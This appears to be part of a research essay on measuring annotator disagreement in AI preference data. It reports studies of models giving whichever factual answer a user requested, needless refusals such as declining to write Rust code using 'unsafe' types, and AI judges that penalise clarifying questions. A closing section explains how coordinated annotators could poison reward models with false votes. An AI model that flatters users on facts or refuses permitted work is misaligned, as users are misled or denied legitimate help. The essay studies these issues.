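| Predicted ratings from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.648 |

The study reports an improvement of 0.16 over standard reward models, from 0.489 to 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The gap on MultiPref is about the same. The standard models did slightly worse than guessing, so the improvement over guessing is a little smaller, at 0.12 to 0.15.

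A detector with an AUROC of 0.648 is weak at flagging divided pairs. If its scores for divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the divided pairs also flags 30 percent of the others. Strongly divided pairs make up 15 percent of HelpSteer2, so about 23 percent of flags would be correct. A correct flag shows only that annotators diverge, and developers are looking for divided pairs that involve safety or refusing a request. Only about 4 percent of the hand-coded diverging pairs from HelpSteer2 did. If that share also applies to the correctly flagged pairs, about one flag in a hundred would mark such a pair.

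### Predicting disagreement from the text

Users' prompts come without annotators' votes, so an assistant has to predict from the text whether people would disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model read the annotation guidelines and estimated what share of annotators would choose a label. If that share is p, the variance of the votes is p(1 − p), which is highest for an even split. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

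| Task | Best prompted language model | Best small model trained on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | 0.23 | 0.02 |

For chatbot answers, which matter most for this purpose, the best correlation accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a split among four or five people depends heavily on chance.

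Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, did worse than ordinary chat models on items that sharply divided annotators. Ni and colleagues read a sample of cases where the two kinds of model made different predictions. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model's prediction assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model's took people's different backgrounds into account.

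Neither kind did well on those items, though. On each item, the minority received between a third and half of the votes, so a program that always predicted an even split would miss the true share by at most 17 percentage points, and by 10 points on a 3 to 2 vote. On HelpSteer2, the best language model missed by 18 points on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict better.

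### Panels of AI models

Another approach is to let several AI models vote and see where they disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models and the three researchers classified the texts under the same written rules, for example by whether a text was about taxes or used moral rhetoric.

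The measure of disagreement among the models was 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models voting one way. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.5 for an even split. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, the average was 0.075 for texts on which all three researchers agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they split. The other seven studies gave nearly the same figures. A vote of 11 to 2 would score 0.26, so the models were usually far from evenly divided even on texts that split the researchers. Still, the difference between the averages is large enough to help choose texts for human review.

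Much of the disagreement came from unclear rules. For one task, identifying statements about an adversary's domestic politics, the team clarified the definitions and added guidance for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Writing the new rules themselves probably helped them agree, but agreement between the researchers and several recent models also rose, to between 0.54 and 0.64.

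An annotation project could clarify its instructions and collect new votes before treating a split among annotators as a difference of values. Higher agreement in the new votes would still need careful interpretation. A rule saying "prefer the answer that condemns eating meat" would also produce high agreement, because it replaces the annotators' values with those of whoever wrote the rule.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to find faults in the rules for the models themselves. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a thrilling story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.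 They scored each answer with another model's rubric, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Three AI judges then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. All five models failed on 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1 percent of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues traced such failures to contradictions and vague wording. For example, under the rules, models should assume good intentions but also avoid helping with harm, and some requests made it impossible to do both. In other cases, disagreement exposed needless refusals, such as declining to write code that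 uses "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust.

Disagreement among models is therefore a useful but imperfect way to find bad rules. Even where OpenAI's models disagreed most, at least one complied with the rules about 90 percent of the time. The judges agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.42). The researchers designed every request around a conflict of values, so the experiment can't show whether disagreement among models distinguishes such requests from factual questions.

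Agreement among models can also hide a problem. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues thought this broke the rule about presenting any point on an opinion spectrum, partly because vaccines have become politically controversial. They were applying the behavioral criterion, but public controversy doesn't change the evidence on vaccines. Even so, requesting a one-sided essay is different from asking whether vaccines are safe, so a company could allow the essay and still require an accurate answer to the question.

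### Matching the answer to the cause

| Why annotators disagree | Example | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes or false beliefs | Whether Reno is west of Los Angeles | A direct answer |
| Insufficient evidence | Whether anything lives under the ice of Europa | A direct account of what is known and unknown |
| Missing information | An invitation for "next Friday" | A clarifying question, or a stated assumption |
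| Taste | A short or long explanation of bicycle gears | Adaptation to the user |
| Opposing values | Whether it is wrong to eat meat | A survey of reasonable views |
| Whether to help with something dangerous | Instructions for a weapon | A safety rule that no vote can override |

A single prompt can need more than one of these, since a question of values often rests partly on facts.

Adapting to the user works for length and tone, but it is a fault when it changes the facts a model gives. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases*, gave six models a user's belief, told them to focus on evidence that supported or challenged it, and asked for a yes or no. The prompts came in opposite pairs, so a model that ignored the instruction would give the answer the instruction favored 50 percent of the time. The actual rates ranged from 59 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84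 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

On whether DNA carries genetic information, the rate across all models was 63 percent. If the models otherwise answered correctly, this implies that about a quarter of the time they gave whichever answer the user had asked for. The rate was 75 percent on whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but some models defended "no" by pointing out that the rule fails on curved surfaces. The prompts were also ambiguous because they requested one-sided evidence and then a verdict. When users only stated their belief, the rates on the three scientific and mathematical topics were between 48 and 52 percent, so a stated belief alone had little effect on the models' answers to these factual questions.

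Adas and colleagues listed the cause of climate change among their "opinion-based" topics, along with abortion. An assistant that sorted prompts the same way would describe a range of opinions when asked what causes climate change, even though that question has a well-supported answer.

### How Apertus handles controversial prompts

The training of Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, treated controversial prompts separately from others. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* that these prompts were flagged based on their text, not on annotators' votes. A language model, Qwen3-32B, labeled prompts as controversial if their answers depend on ideology and often have no neutral version. The team then added prompts from other sources, including the PRISM conversations about values and controversies.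 The final set had 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 others.

A standard reward model scored the candidate answers to ordinary prompts. Qwen3-32B scored the answers to controversial prompts from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. Training then favored the higher-scoring answers for both sets of prompts.

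The team checked the flag against 800 labels from volunteers and found it 73 percent accurate. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 percent of the items, so no classifier could have matched all the volunteers. Still, if one prompt in ten were controversial and the flag were right 73 percent of the time on both kinds of prompt, only 23 percent of the prompts it flagged would be controversial.

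Those false alarms may do little harm here. The charter's second principle calls for verified facts and sound reasoning, so a judge that applies it properly should still reward the correct answer to a factual question flagged by mistake. False alarms would do much more harm if every flagged question automatically got a two-sided answer.

In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97.3 percent of those with an opinion agreed that chatbots should follow each of the charter's principles. But people who agree that an assistant should handle value conflicts openly may disagree about whether a particular answer does so. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge on answers that Qwen3-32B had made progressively worse, and judging those is easier than choosing between two competent answers about abortion. The same model also flagged the prompts and wrote some of the candidate answers,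 so any political slant it has could enter at all three stages.

### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI says it is cautious on contested questions because it doesn't want to decide them for everyone. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In an earlier summary of the rules, OpenAI tells models to default to objectivity and avoid steering users with an agenda.

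The rules treat evidence differently. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, factual answers should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. The two instructions can be hard to combine. A parent in that study wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one with no false statements. One AI judge accepted it, while another objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate.

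Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a choice between giving a model clear rules and cultivating its judgment. It mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants, and sets firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trained Claude not to sway users on "high-stakes political questions" or imply that one ideology is superior.

In Anthropic's own test of even-handedness from November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. A high score is a good sign on questions such as abortion, but it would be a bad sign if a model got it by treating both answers as equally good on a factual question that divides the parties, such as whether unemployment fell under Reagan.

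### Judges that penalize careful answers

Developers often use an AI judge to compare models, and a judge can undo these policies by preferring a different kind of answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, a judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8 percent of MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1 percent). When one answer to a divisive prompt complied and the other refused, the complying answer won 68 percent of the time and lost 18 percent of the time.

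The judge also scored clarifying questions lower. On a set of unclear requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked what the user meant. Covering the interpretations may be more convenient when there are only two and each can be answered briefly. But a developer who tuned a model to this judge's scores would teach it not to ask, even when the interpretations call for very different work.

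The study proposes removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. Among the 50 WildBench prompts that its detector ranked as most divisive, 21 had one model comply and another refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, at least one model responded with a clarifying question, and that answer lost five times.

Removing divisive prompts from a benchmark stops it from penalizing a model for a reasonable policy. But then nobody tests how models handle the prompts that most need special treatment. A weak detector will also sometimes remove a factual question that people merely find hard. *Diverging Preferences* suggests that benchmark makers examine the flagged prompts before removing them. They could also move the divisive ones to a separate test that scores each model against its own stated policy, such as asking for clarification when a request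 is unclear.

### Weighing the two errors

How sure a developer should be before treating a prompt as contested depends on the cost of each error. If p is the probability that the prompt is contested, special treatment is worthwhile when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

In the earlier example, a 3 to 2 vote gave a 21 percent chance that a prompt was contested. At that chance, special treatment is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 3.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. Knowing that the votes followed two camps raised the chance to 72 percent, which makes special treatment worthwhile unless a false alarm is more than 2.6 times as harmful as a miss.

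The harm from an error varies widely by subject. A false alarm about the location of Reno wastes a few seconds, but a parent who hears that views differ on vaccine spacing may delay a child's protection against measles. Misses are often less visible, because each user sees only one confident answer. A model that tells millions of people that eating meat is wrong could shift public opinion without any single conversation looking harmful. The harm is more concrete in the Pell Grant example, where the students who lose money never learn what the chatbot left out.

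Developers can also make false alarms less harmful, as Apertus may do. If a flag leads the assistant to check the evidence before it presents any views, a factual question flagged by mistake still gets a factual answer. An assistant that responds to a flag by immediately saying that people disagree will create false balance whenever the flag is wrong.

### Annotators who disagree on purpose

Everything so far assumes that annotators vote sincerely. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by how often they win against all the others, if annotators compare every pair equally often. This ranking is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule under which people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

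Suppose five annotators compare three answers about eating meat, two at a time. Answer A condemns it, B surveys the main positions and C defends it. Three annotators prefer B, then A, then C. The other two prefer A, then B, then C. If all five vote by their true preferences, B wins eight votes across the three pairs, A wins seven and C wins none, so training favors B.

Now suppose the two annotators who prefer A falsely rank C above B. B drops to six votes, C gets two and A still has seven, so training favors A, the condemnation, although three of the five annotators prefer B to it. The false votes also turn a unanimous preference for B over C into a 3 to 2 split, which could wrongly trigger a flag meant for real conflicts of values.

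An organized group of annotators that can't win a majority might still create enough disagreement to trigger the flag and make the assistant treat a settled question as open. If each annotator is right about a fact 95 percent of the time, five of them split 3 to 2 only about 2 percent of the time. If a fifth of the pool always votes for the false answer, the share of 3-to-2 splits rises to 33 percent. Cautious scoring could give such a group even more power, because an answer's score would depend on the 1 percent of people who like it least.

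The proof shows that annotators can gain by misreporting, but not that any have done so. To gain this way, they would need to recognize the prompts they care about and coordinate their votes. That is harder when a project assigns prompts at random and prevents annotators from contacting one another. The Telegram campaign against a Community Note shows that people will coordinate when they can choose what to rate.

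The usual quality checks would mostly miss annotators who organize to cast false votes. These annotators can answer control items correctly, and they will repeat their false votes as reliably as sincere annotators repeat their honest ones. Written reasons are harder to fake on a factual question, but on a question of values, a strategic annotator can copy the reasons that sincere people give.
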